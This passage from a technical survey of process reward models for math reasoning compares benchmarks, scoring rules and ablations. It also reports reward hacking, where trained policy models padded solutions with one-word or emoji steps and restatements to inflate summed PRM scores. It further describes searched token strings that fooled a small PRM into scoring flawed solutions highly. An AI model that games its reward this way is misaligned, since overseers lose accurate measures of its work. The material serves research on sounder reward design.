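*SCAN* partly repeats Qwen's test. It compares the open PRMs on a shared set of solutions from the same policy model, using four problem sets and the minimum step score. The PRM trained on human labels scored 69.3, the one trained on Math-Shepherd scored 68.3, and majority vote scored 68.7. The order of the two PRMs matches ProcessBench, but the test did not include the PRMs that produced the reversal, which were trained on Qwen's own Monte Carlo and judge labels.

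### Do better error-finders choose better solutions?

Zhang and colleagues tested ten PRMs with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on both ProcessBench and best-of-8. In their published scores, the correlation between the two averages is 0.71, so models that were better at finding errors also tended to choose better solutions. However, much of this correlation comes from Qwen's released 7B model, which is far ahead on both tests. Without it, the correlation is 0.33, which is too weak to mean much with nine models. With the team's best-of-64 scores instead of best-of-8, the correlation across all ten models is 0.53.

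The link also depends on the policy model. The best-of-8 results in *SCAN* correlate with the PRMs' ProcessBench scores at 0.82 for solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, but at only 0.34 for solutions by Llama 3.1 8B. On the Llama solutions, Skywork's 7B PRM came first with 57.5. The second version of EurusPRM, an implicit PRM, was next with 57.4, although it scores only 31.3 on ProcessBench. Qwen's 7B PRM scored 55.4, below the 56.3 of the PRM trained on human labels.

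*SCAN* attributes such differences to the labels. According to the paper, Monte Carlo labels give a coarse signal about the quality of a whole solution, which is enough for choosing among solutions, while labels from a strong judge also teach a PRM where the errors are. EurusPRM learned from final answers, not Monte Carlo labels, and its strong results also suggest that a coarse signal can be enough for choosing. But two PRMs from the RLHFlow project, which were trained on Monte Carlo labels, scored only 53.3 and 53.2 on the same Llama solutions.

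One PRM can also be much better than another at finding errors but hardly better at selecting answers. FreePRM, which learns from final answers, scored 24.1 points higher on ProcessBench than a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels. Sun and colleagues report only that, in best-of-N tests with four policy models, it matches PRMs trained on automatic labels.

The evidence shows that a best-of-N score is a poor guide to how well a PRM finds errors, but it does not establish that better error-finders are worse at choosing solutions. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey that analyses Qwen's results, similarly distinguishes a step's validity from its utility, meaning how much it helps to reach the right answer, and treats the two as complementary. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends reporting a step-level score alongside any outcome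 accuracy for a PRM.

### Qwen's released models

Qwen's two released PRMs, trained with consensus filtering, did better in best-of-N than the PRMs from the label comparison. The next table compares them with Skywork's 7B PRM and Qwen's 72B ORM. Zhang and colleagues tested the ORM on ProcessBench by having it rescore the solution after each added step. The best-of-64 column covers six problem sets that only partly overlap with the seven in the best-of-8 columns.

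| Method | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8, 7B policy model | Best-of-8, 72B policy model | Best-of-64, 7B policy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | 66.2 | 70.2 | 56.3 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 42.1 | 64.8 | 69.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 73.5 | 67.6 | 69.9 | 56.1 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 78.3 | 69.3 | 70.7 | 59.2 |
| Qwen ORM, 72B | 38.9 | 68.9 | 70.8 | 60.5 |
| Upper limit (pass@N) | – | 74.7 | 77.5 | 76.3 |

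Best-of-N results reveal little about how well a model finds errors, as the two 72B models show. The PRM scores about twice as high as the ORM on ProcessBench, but in best-of-8 they are only 0.4 points apart with the smaller policy model and 0.1 apart with the larger one. In best-of-64, the ORM leads by 1.3 points, but only because it gets four more of the 30 AIME problems right. Without AIME, the PRM would lead by about 1 point.

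The 7B PRM beat majority vote on all seven sets in best-of-8 with the 7B policy model, but it did slightly worse than the vote with the 72B policy model and in best-of-64. The 72B model's solutions may contain mistakes that a much smaller PRM cannot detect. A larger N makes a vote steadier, but it also gives a PRM more chances to overrate a wrong solution, and one overrated solution is enough to make it fail.

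Skywork's PRM scored below majority vote here, although its model card reported it scoring above. With the 7B policy model, it trailed by 1.4 points in best-of-8, and nearly all of that gap comes from Minerva Math and MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and technology. It matched majority vote on the other five sets. The two tests' results on mathematics therefore differ less than the averages suggest.

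Zhang and colleagues also used language models as judges to choose among the eight solutions. Accuracy was 65.3% when QwQ-32B-Preview marked every step and the solution with the highest share of correct steps was chosen. It was 67.6%, the same as with Qwen's 7B PRM, when QwQ-32B-Preview compared solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament. The 2.3-point difference between the two procedures is more than twice the gap between Monte Carlo and human labels.

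### Choosing one step at a time

A PRM can also guide a policy model while it writes a solution. In the search experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the PRM picked one of eight candidates for each step. Qwen's 72B PRM only matched its 72B ORM, which chose among complete solutions, even though error-finding should be more useful during search, when the PRM can reject a bad step before the solution builds on it. Qwen's 7B PRM reached 63.5% and Skywork's 7B PRM 62.2%, compared with 62.5% for majority vote.

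The gap between the two 7B PRMs comes almost entirely from MMLU STEM, where Qwen's scored 69.6% and Skywork's 60.1%. Both averaged 62.5% on the other six sets, even though Qwen's PRM leads by 31.4 points on ProcessBench. One reason that lead doesn't show up here may be that this search never backtracks. It keeps the best of eight candidates even if all are poor, and it cannot abandon a correct step that doesn't lead to a solution.

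Liu and colleagues studied search more widely, using policy models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and several PRMs, including the Skywork and Qwen families. They compared best-of-N with beam search and with a variant that runs several separate beam searches to keep solutions diverse. The best method depended on the PRM. Best-of-N usually beat search with Math-Shepherd's PRM and the two from RLHFlow, and on MATH, search with these PRMs could do worse than majority vote. Search usually worked better with Skywork's and Qwen's PRMs. A PRM that misjudges an unfamiliar policy model's solutions does more damage in search than in best-of-N, because it can misdirect the solution at every step.

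They also found that better error-finders gave better results on MATH. Their fitted curve is

$$Y=7.66\log X+44.31$$

where $X$ is the PRM's error-finding score and $Y$ is the accuracy it achieves. If the logarithm is natural, doubling $X$ adds about 5.3 points. This is more encouraging than the comparison of Qwen's and Skywork's 7B models above, but the curve rests on a handful of PRMs that also differ in size and base model.

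Another of their tests compared rules for turning the PRMs' scores into a final answer on 500 MATH problems. Some rules chose the highest-scoring solution, and others added up the scores of all solutions with the same answer. Depending on the rule, accuracy ranged from 83.0% to 87.0% with Skywork's 7B PRM, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% with Qwen's. Liu and colleagues attribute Qwen's narrower range to its use of a judge, which removed many wrong steps labelled as right from the training data and so made high scores more trustworthy. Majority vote on the same solutions reached 86.8% and 87.6% respectively, so neither PRM added more than 0.2 points at this stage.

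PRMs helped weak policy models most. With the best method for each model, a 1B Llama model's accuracy on these problems rose from 26.0% with a single solution to 66.2%, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's rose from 83.8% to 91.8%. Majority vote alone reached 39.0% and 87.2%, respectively. With a budget of 512 solutions, the 1B model scored 72.2%, beating the 71.4% that the 405B Llama model scored with a single solution, as the paper's title suggests. However, the 1B model did worse than the 405B model on AIME, and the "1B" excludes the PRM, which can be much larger than the policy model. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy model, replacing the 7B PRM with the 72B one raised accuracy from 88.0% to 91.0%.

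### PRMs and ORMs under the same conditions

Qwen's PRMs and ORM differ in both training data and form of supervision, so their results do not show which form is better for choosing solutions. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, finds that PRMs usually beat ORMs on MATH. In OpenAI's 2023 test, for example, the PRM scored 78.2% and the ORM scored 72.4%. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics.

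Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, ran a closer comparison. From the same base model, they trained a PRM and an ORM that return scores directly, as Qwen's do, and a generative version of each that writes out a check first. For mathematics, they trained on PRM800K and tested best-of-16 on GSM8K and MATH. The PRM beat the ORM, and with a 1.5B base model the ORM did worse than majority vote. The ORM's training label for each solution was a single human verdict on whether every step was right, so the PRM's advantage came from labels that showed where the error was.

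The team then trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects including law, history and physics. Llama 3.1 70B supplied the step labels, and an 8B Llama model wrote the solutions. The table shows accuracy over all 14 subjects.

| Method | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.2 |
| ORM | 65.4 |
| PRM | 65.6 |
| Generative PRM | 64.3 |
| Generative ORM | 70.0 |
| Upper limit (pass@16) | 86.1 |

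The PRM's advantage over the ORM disappeared. The 0.2-point difference is smaller than the effect of minor training choices, since halving the learning rate lowered the PRM's score by 1.5 points. The generative ORM was clearly best, but it took more than 100 times as long per solution as the models that return scores directly.

Lee and colleagues offer several reasons for the PRMs' weaker results. One concerns length. If a PRM multiplies its step scores, the error in the logarithm of the product is the sum of the errors at each step. Let $\Delta$ be this total error for a solution of $T$ steps, and suppose that each step adds a variance of at least $\sigma^2$ on average. If errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated and no covariance is below $-\rho$, then

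$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]\ge(\sigma^2-2k\rho)\,T$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and independent errors, the total is typically off by at least 0.2 after 4 steps and by 1.0 after 100, or a factor of 2.7 in the product. The team contrasts this with an ORM, but its proof assumes that the ORM's error has a limit that does not depend on length. The theorem is about the product, whereas the main experiments used the minimum. Across the 14 subjects, the generative PRM's advantage over majority vote shrank as solutions got longer (correlation −0.61), but the ordinary PRM's advantage had almost no correlation with length (−0.06).

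Another reason bears on Qwen's explanation of the reversed ranking. About 15% of the solutions in ProcessBench reach the right answer despite an error in the steps. When the team tested whether its models could predict if the final answer was correct, both kinds of PRM did especially badly on these solutions. A larger base model improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, possibly because larger PRMs more closely follow the rule that a solution fails at its first error.

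This supports the mechanism Zhang and colleagues proposed, since a strict PRM does lose credit on such solutions when only the answer counts. Lee and colleagues treat the low scores as failures to notice that the solution recovered. But ProcessBench marks only the first error, so some of these solutions may have recovered, while others may have reached the answer by luck or through an invalid argument. A low score is right for those others if the user needs sound reasoning.

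The outcome reward models (ORMs) also used the steps. Replacing the steps before the final answer with steps from other solutions sharply reduced the ORMs' performance, so they were not relying only on memorised correct answers.

The generative PRM's training data may also have hurt its performance. The team used consensus filtering, keeping a written check only if its verdicts matched the step labels up to the first error. Long solutions offer more chances for a mismatch, so the filter removed many of them and left training solutions much shorter than those in the test. Subjects with a larger difference between training and test lengths tended to show smaller gains over majority vote. But accuracy did not improve when the team loosened the filter and kept more long solutions, so the shortage of long examples is at most part of the explanation.

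Solutions from reasoning models are harder for external PRMs to score because they are long and often include self-corrections. The survey of reward models cites work on models such as DeepSeek-R1 in which selecting solutions by the model's own internal signals gave final-answer accuracy at least 3.3% higher than selecting them with an external PRM.

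## Whether the models score steps or final answers

Zhang and colleagues argue that many process reward models (PRMs) had in effect become outcome reward models (ORMs), judging a solution mostly by its final answer. They attribute this to developers tuning their models on best-of-N. To support the claim, they looked at how PRM scores are distributed within a solution.

### Where the lowest score falls

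The Qwen team had several PRMs score every step of the solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote for the best-of-8 test, and recorded which step got the lowest score. With Skywork's 7B PRM, Math-Shepherd's PRM and both versions of EurusPRM, the final step, which usually states the answer, scored lowest in more than 40% of solutions. The share was far smaller with Qwen's two released PRMs.

The position of the lowest score matters because that score largely decides which solution wins. Under the minimum rule, it is the solution's whole score. Under the product rule, it is an upper limit, since multiplying by other scores between 0 and 1 cannot raise it. Here are two invented candidates:

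| Candidate | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4, the answer | Product | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

A scores higher than B on each of the first three steps, but B wins under both the product and the minimum because A's final step, which states the answer, scores only 0.20. If that step scored 0.90, A's product would be 0.82 and A would win under both rules. Under the product, a single low score only tends to decide the outcome, because many slightly doubtful steps can also give a solution a low product.

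In eight-step solutions, the lowest score would fall on the last step 12.5% of the time by chance, so a share above 40% is unlikely to be a coincidence. Tuning on best-of-N is one of several possible causes.

Some solutions do go wrong at the end, for instance by miscopying a result or answering the wrong question, and a PRM that checked every step properly would also give those final steps the lowest score. A low final score can also reflect an earlier mistake, because the PRM has processed the whole solution by then. Zhang and colleagues do not split the 40% by whether the answer was correct or compare the low-scoring steps with errors marked by people.

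The training labels are another possible explanation. A perfect value model would give the final step a score of 0 in a wrong solution, since its chance of success is gone, and 1 in a right solution. The lowest score would therefore fall on the final step in nearly all wrong solutions and almost no right ones, so the share of solutions with their lowest score there would be close to the policy model's error rate. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct averages 64.4% accuracy on four problem sets when it generates one solution per problem. On those problems, a perfect value model would give the final step the lowest score about 36% of the time, without any tuning on best-of-N. Math-Shepherd's PRM learned from Monte Carlo labels and EurusPRM from final answers, so both could be expected to behave like value models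 from the start. Skywork has not said how it labelled its steps.

Qwen's training data pushes its own PRMs away from giving the final step the lowest score. The team removes every step after the first error, so training rarely includes the final step of a wrong solution. The labels in PRM800K also stop at the first error, which may be why Qwen's baseline PRM gave the flamingo solution's wrong final answer a score of 0.94. If a PRM rarely gives its lowest score to the final step, the reason may therefore be partly this cut and not better judgement of the earlier steps.

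Zhang and colleagues infer the proposed cause from how developers usually work. Nobody in this debate has tested it, which would require developing two PRMs from the same data, tuning one on best-of-N and the other on error-finding.

### Errors that leave the answer right

Solutions with a right answer and a wrong step provide a more direct test, because a model that scores only answers would not mark them down. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such solutions, written by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, into several types. In some, the error does not affect what the question asks for, as when a solution finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for the absolute value of x. Others divide by x without checking that it is not zero, which does not affect the answer because x turns out to be 2. Other types include numerical coincidences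 and "miracle steps", where the right expression suddenly follows invalid reasoning.

ProcessBench contains 521 of these solutions, only seven of them from GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM located the first error in each of the benchmark's four subsets, then averaged the four rates. Skywork's 7B PRM reached 27.8%, and no PRM from outside the Qwen team reached 30%. The PRM that Qwen trained on PRM800K reached 38.2%, and Qwen's released models reached 53.9% and 58.1%.

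This average gives the seven GSM8K cases as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Skywork's PRM located four of the seven, which raised its average considerably, but it located only 86 errors (16.5%) over all 521 cases. The 72B Qwen model instead scores higher over all cases, at 65.6% compared with its average of 58.1%.

A low rate does not show that a PRM is scoring answers, because the PRM may miss errors just as often when the answer is wrong. The last two columns of the table use the published results to compare the two cases, averaging the rates for MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. GSM8K is left out because it has so few cases with a right answer.

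| PRM | Average of four sets, right answer | All 521 cases, right answer | Three harder sets, right answer | Three harder sets, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 13.9% | 14.0% | 13.7% | 16.1% |
| Skywork 7B | 27.8% | 16.5% | 18.0% | 26.8% |
| EurusPRM, second version | 27.4% | 21.5% | 22.2% | 30.1% |
| Trained on PRM800K, 7B | 38.2% | 33.4% | 36.6% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9% | 55.7% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
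| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.1% | 65.6% | 67.9% | 69.5% |

Skywork's PRM and EurusPRM depend to some extent on the final answer. They locate errors 8 to 9 percentage points less often when the answer is right, while the gap is under 3 points for the other four PRMs. Skywork's gap comes mainly from MATH, where its PRM located 47.0% of the errors in solutions with a wrong answer and 26.6% in those with a right one. The errors in solutions with a right answer do not seem harder to find, since the PRM trained on PRM800K located 50.0% of them, compared with 47.6% in solutions with a wrong answer.

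Math-Shepherd's PRM does not fit the claim as well. It often gives its lowest score to the final step, but it misses most errors whether the answer is right or wrong. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* offers a simpler explanation for this leniency. Even failed solutions usually contain several correct steps before the first error, so correct steps can outnumber wrong ones in the training data. A PRM trained on such data with an ordinary loss tends to score any plausible-looking step highly.

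The Qwen models have higher rates, but they also flag many sound solutions. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell flawed solutions from sound ones among ProcessBench's right-answer solutions, without having to name the step. Qwen's 72B PRM flagged 91.0% of the flawed solutions, but only 74.3% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. For the 7B PRM, the figures were 83.5% and 76.6%. Ding and colleagues found that models with this pattern often object to trivial matters, such as an unsimplified fraction. The 72B model flagged 91.0% of the flawed solutions but located the first error in only 65.6%, so in roughly a quarter of them it objected to the wrong step.

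### An outcome model on partial solutions

Zhang and colleagues also ran the opposite test, using an ORM to find errors. Qwen's 72B ORM, which rescored each solution after every added step, averaged 38.9 on ProcessBench. Math-Shepherd's PRM, both EurusPRMs, both RLHFlow PRMs and Skywork's 1.5B PRM scored lower, between 26.6 and 36.4. Skywork's 7B PRM scored slightly higher, at 42.1, but on OlympiadBench it located only 17.9% of the errors, compared with 28.1% for the ORM.

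An ORM trained without step labels can therefore match or beat PRMs trained with them, so a ProcessBench score in the thirties is weak evidence that a PRM learned much from its step labels. The ORM had about ten times as many parameters as most of these PRMs, however, so a 7B ORM would have made a fairer comparison.

Unlike most PRMs, the ORM also often rejected error-free solutions. It accepted only 46.1% of those in GSM8K, compared with 91.7% for Math-Shepherd's PRM. One likely reason is that it was trained to score complete solutions, so it may score an unfinished one as if it were wrong.

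The result also makes "acts like an ORM" a milder criticism than it sounds, because predicting whether a solution will end in the right answer requires some sensitivity to its steps. Nikulkov's value function could locate errors for the same reason.

### Last step, product or minimum

Zhang and colleagues report that the last step's score works better for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or minimum of the step scores works better for the others. This is what one would expect if the PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels predict the final answer. The full results don't always follow this pattern. The table gives best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven problem sets, for solutions from two policy models. Each cell lists the results for the last step, the product and the minimum, in that order.

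| PRM | 7B policy model | 72B policy model |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 64.1 / 64.2 / 64.5 | 68.0 / 68.1 / 68.0 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | 63.9 / 64.2 / 63.4 | 66.6 / 69.4 / 67.5 |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | 63.1 / 64.9 / 63.5 | 67.5 / 69.3 / 67.8 |
| Qwen's PRM trained on Math-Shepherd | 65.4 / 64.3 / 64.9 | 69.3 / 69.5 / 69.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 65.6 / 64.8 / 64.6 | 67.7 / 69.2 / 68.4 |
| EurusPRM, second version | 58.9 / 62.0 / 63.0 | 68.0 / 67.7 / 69.6 |
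| Trained on PRM800K, 7B | 64.7 / 64.9 / 65.6 | 68.6 / 69.4 / 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.1 / 67.6 / 67.1 | 69.5 / 69.9 / 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.5 / 69.3 / 69.2 | 70.7 / 70.7 / 70.6 |

With the 7B policy model, scoring a response by its last step works best for Skywork's PRM and for the PRM that Qwen trained on Math-Shepherd's data. It does not work best for Math-Shepherd's own PRM or the two RLHFlow models, although all three were trained on Monte Carlo labels. For EurusPRM it is the worst rule by several points, which is unexpected for a model that supposedly scores final answers. With the 72B policy model, it is not the outright best rule for any of these PRMs.

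Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on Chinese problem sets. Scoring a solution by its last step was again never the best rule for Math-Shepherd's PRM, RLHFlow's or EurusPRM. Contrary to the reported pattern, it was the best rule for the PRM trained on human labels when the solutions came from the 72B policy model, at 83.3% against 82.4% for the product of the step scores.

MMLU STEM, a multiple-choice set, strongly affects the averages. With the 72B policy model, RLHFlow's Mistral-data PRM scored 67.1% on it using the last step's score and 83.4% using the product of the step scores. With the 7B policy model and MMLU STEM excluded, the last step beats the product by 0.4 points for Math-Shepherd's PRM and by 0.7 for RLHFlow's Mistral-data PRM, but loses by 1.2 for RLHFlow's DeepSeek-data PRM. So the last step may suit some Monte Carlo PRMs on ordinary mathematics problems, but the differences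 are small and vary by PRM.

Two earlier papers reported results similar to those of Zhang and colleagues. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that using the last step's score worked poorly for PRMs trained on PRM800K and much better for those trained on Math-Shepherd's labels or on outcomes. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), a PRM trained on soft Monte Carlo labels also did best with the last step's score. Its developers note that this amounts to using the PRM as an ORM, yet it still beat an actual ORM. They suggest that learning to score steps may mainly improve a model's internal representation of the solution. If so, relying on the last score is a reasonable way to use what the PRM has learned and doesn't mean that step-level training failed.

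A rule other than the three may also work best. When Liu and colleagues compared rules on MATH, Skywork's 7B PRM reached 84.4% with the last step's score and 85.8% with the average, which is the rule Skywork uses.

### Removing parts of the input

Score patterns can only suggest what a PRM relies on. Xu and colleagues at Salesforce tested this more directly by removing or changing parts of the PRM's input. They used both Skywork PRMs to choose among solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, ranking each solution by its last step's score. The table shows best-of-8 accuracy averaged over four problem sets.

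| What the PRM reads | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| Solution without the question | 66.0 | 65.8 |
| Question and second half of the steps | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| Question and first half of the steps | 64.2 | 64.3 |
| Full solution with another problem's question | 65.2 | 64.4 |
| No PRM, a single solution | 64.4 | 64.4 |

Removing the second half of the steps left the PRMs no better than taking a single solution, while removing the first half left them with more than half of their advantage over a single solution. This is consistent with the PRMs relying heavily on the end of a solution, but the evidence is weak because the whole advantage is only about 2 points. Removing the second half also hurt performance more with 16 solutions per problem, but removing the first half hurt it more with four.

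The team also removed all the steps and left only the final answer. This changed the 1.5B PRM's scores more than any other cut did. If the PRM scored only answers, its scores should hardly have changed, so the result counts against the strongest version of the outcome claim, although part of the change may reflect how unusual a bare answer is as input.

Xu and colleagues argue instead that, since the PRMs chose almost as well without the question, such models check whether a solution is internally consistent, not whether it solves the problem. However, a solution usually repeats most of the question's information. A reader can tell from the flamingo solution alone that returning six repainted birds does not leave 18 pink ones. They need the question only to catch mistakes such as starting with 16 flamingos instead of 18.

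Swapping in another problem's question did more harm than removing the question. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy model, RLHFlow's DeepSeek-data PRM reached 33.0% with the right question, 31.1% with none and 23.2% with a wrong one, below the 24.8% for a single solution. The drop shows that the PRM compares the solution with the question when there is one. Xu and colleagues treat this as further evidence of a preference for consistency, but a careful human marker given the wrong question would also reject every solution and have no basis for choosing among them. In a related test, changing the numbers in the question affected the 1.5B Skywork PRM's scores even more, especially on GSM8K.

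### Later tests with altered solutions

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, extended this approach to Qwen's 7B PRM, using altered versions of ProcessBench problems and solutions. The table shows the average change in each PRM's score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Change | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Remove the question | −0.20 | −0.07 |
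| Change the question's numbers | −0.45 | −0.85 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.15 | −0.78 |

The team concludes that current PRMs detect fluent writing and do not verify reasoning. The third row is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because both scores fall sharply when only the question's numbers change, even though the solution is just as fluent.

The team used the last step's score for Skywork and the minimum for Qwen, which may explain why Qwen's PRM seems more sensitive to individual steps in the fourth row. A bad sentence early in a solution lowers the minimum even if every later score stays high. The inserted assumptions may also be irrelevant to the result. In one example, the team added a sentence to a solution about a remainder, stating that a and b are both greater than 20. If the rest of the solution never uses this, its chance of reaching the right answer hardly changes,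 so a value model's score should hardly change either. The team also tested swapped questions, but its text and summary table are inconsistent about which PRM's scores changed more.

Skywork's smaller PRM was easy to fool. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise its score when added to the end of a flawed solution. On eight solutions not used in the search, the average score rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The strings were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". The same method raised the 7B Skywork PRM's score only from 0.32 to 0.38 and did not raise the score of Qwen's 7B PRM. For Qwen, the team placed the string before the solution instead of after it, so the two families were not tested in quite the same way.

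The length of a solution or its steps can also influence a PRM. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a search guided by RLHFlow's Mistral-data PRM favoured short solutions and reached a wrong answer, while one guided by the DeepSeek-data PRM produced more text and reached the right answer. The first PRM may have favoured short solutions because the steps in its training data average 46.6 tokens, compared with 58.4 for the second.

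*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) used 4,687 solutions to test changes that should not affect whether a solution is correct. Adding steps that restated earlier ones raised the score from Qwen's PRM by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases. Math-Shepherd's PRM was more sensitive to the order of the steps. Rearranging them, while keeping each step after those it depended on, lowered the correlation between its scores and correct final answers from 0.381 to 0.229.

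How much padding helps depends on the scoring rule. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and someone adds $m$ steps with an average score of $\bar r_{\text{new}}$, the overall average changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}}-\bar r)$$

assuming that the original steps keep their scores. The flamingo solution averages 0.71 over four steps. Two restatements scored at 0.99 would raise it to 0.80, without correcting the count in step 2. Under the minimum rule, the solution would still score 0.23.

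## Process reward models as a training signal

Zhang and colleagues left open how best to use PRMs in reinforcement learning. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that Qwen had trained its Qwen2.5-Math models with an ORM's estimate of correctness as an additional reward. Other teams have since trained policy models against PRMs, including PRMs from Skywork and Qwen. The policy models often learned to raise their PRM scores without solving more problems.

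### From step scores to rewards

In reinforcement learning, the policy model writes several solutions to a problem, a reward rates each one, and the training algorithm makes the better-rated solutions more likely. Many of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each solution with the others for the same problem. If solution $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

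$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A positive advantage makes the solution more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

The simplest reward checks only the final answer, giving 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This reinforces even flawed solutions if they happen to end in the right answer. If the model samples eight solutions to a hard problem and all are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. A PRM can still rank the eight by the quality of their steps, and it can give each step its own reward.

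However, training exposes flaws in a PRM that best-of-N rarely reveals. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the policy model's outputs is worthless text that the PRM scores highly. With best-of-8, such text would appear on fewer than 0.1% of problems. A training run with 64 problems per update, eight solutions per problem and 500 updates produces 256,000 solutions, so the text would appear about 26 times even if it stayed equally rare. But each high score makes such text more likely, and it can soon dominate the output. Researchers call this reward hacking. The PRM's scores may also become less reliable as the policy model's solutions become less like those the PRM was trained on.

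### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping PRMs

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing its reasoning model R1 but dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the training process.

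Better labels, such as those Qwen obtained with consensus filtering, help with the second problem but do not remove the third, because even a well-trained PRM makes mistakes that a policy model can exploit.

For R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek rewarded only right answers and the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so large gains are possible without step rewards. But DeepSeek gives no measurements from its PRM trials and cautions that its failures do not prove the method unworkable. It also acknowledges that PRMs are good at reranking solutions and guiding search, but says that in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefits were small compared with the extra computation.

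### Why sums invite padding

Gao and colleagues had already seen reward hacking in a small experiment. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH problems, using a reward that combined an answer check with the sum of step scores from a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. The resulting model was less accurate than one trained with the answer check alone. Its solutions grew longer and filled up with very short steps, some just a single word or an emoji. In one solution, an emoji scored 0.20 and the step "ready" scored 0.12. Because the step scores were summed, even low-scoring steps like these increased the reward, and the solution's total reached 146.42.

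The flamingo solution shows the same problem on a smaller scale. The second row adds two restatements of earlier steps, and the third is an invented correct solution.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.99, 0.23, 0.68, 0.94 | 2.84 | 0.23 |
| Wrong, with padding | 0.99, 0.23, 0.68, 0.94, 0.99, 0.99 | 4.82 | 0.23 |
| Correct | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.95 |

Under the sum, the padded wrong solution easily beats the correct one. Under the minimum, padding gains nothing.

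Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies that still use sums. One, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with 0. With a threshold of 0.9, the wrong flamingo solution gets 0, −0.67, −0.22 and 0, and further steps scored at 0.99 add nothing. No step can get a positive reward under Clip, so any positive reward has to come from the answer check. The other remedy, Delta, uses the difference between neighbouring scores, much like Setlur and colleagues' measure of progress. Both remedies made training more stable.

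Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum with the minimum. In reinforcement learning, a step's return is the reward credited to it for everything from that point on. The usual return adds up the scores of the current and later steps. In their method, called PURE, the return depends on the worst step, $w$:

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_1,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

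Steps up to the worst one share its score because they led to it, while later steps get no credit or blame. In practice, the team approximates this rule by multiplying each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

At the team's temperature of $T=0.1$, the double-counting step in the flamingo solution gets about 99% of the weight. The transformed scores add up to 0.24, close to the true minimum of 0.23.

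In one of the team's training examples, a solution has three steps of preliminary thinking followed by six steps of working, some of them wrong. When step rewards are summed, the first step has a return of 2.54, and training makes the preliminary thinking more likely and the wrong working less likely. The policy model can then learn to talk about a problem without solving it. When the return is the approximate minimum of the step rewards, the first step's return is −0.14. Training then makes every step less likely and penalises the first wrong step most.

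### How far the minimum helps

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they summed the step rewards, training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 average accuracy had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. When they used the minimum step reward instead, training remained stable for more than 200 updates. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives results when training also used answer checks for a tenth of the problems.

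| Policy model | Before training | PRM only | Answer check only | PRM and some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
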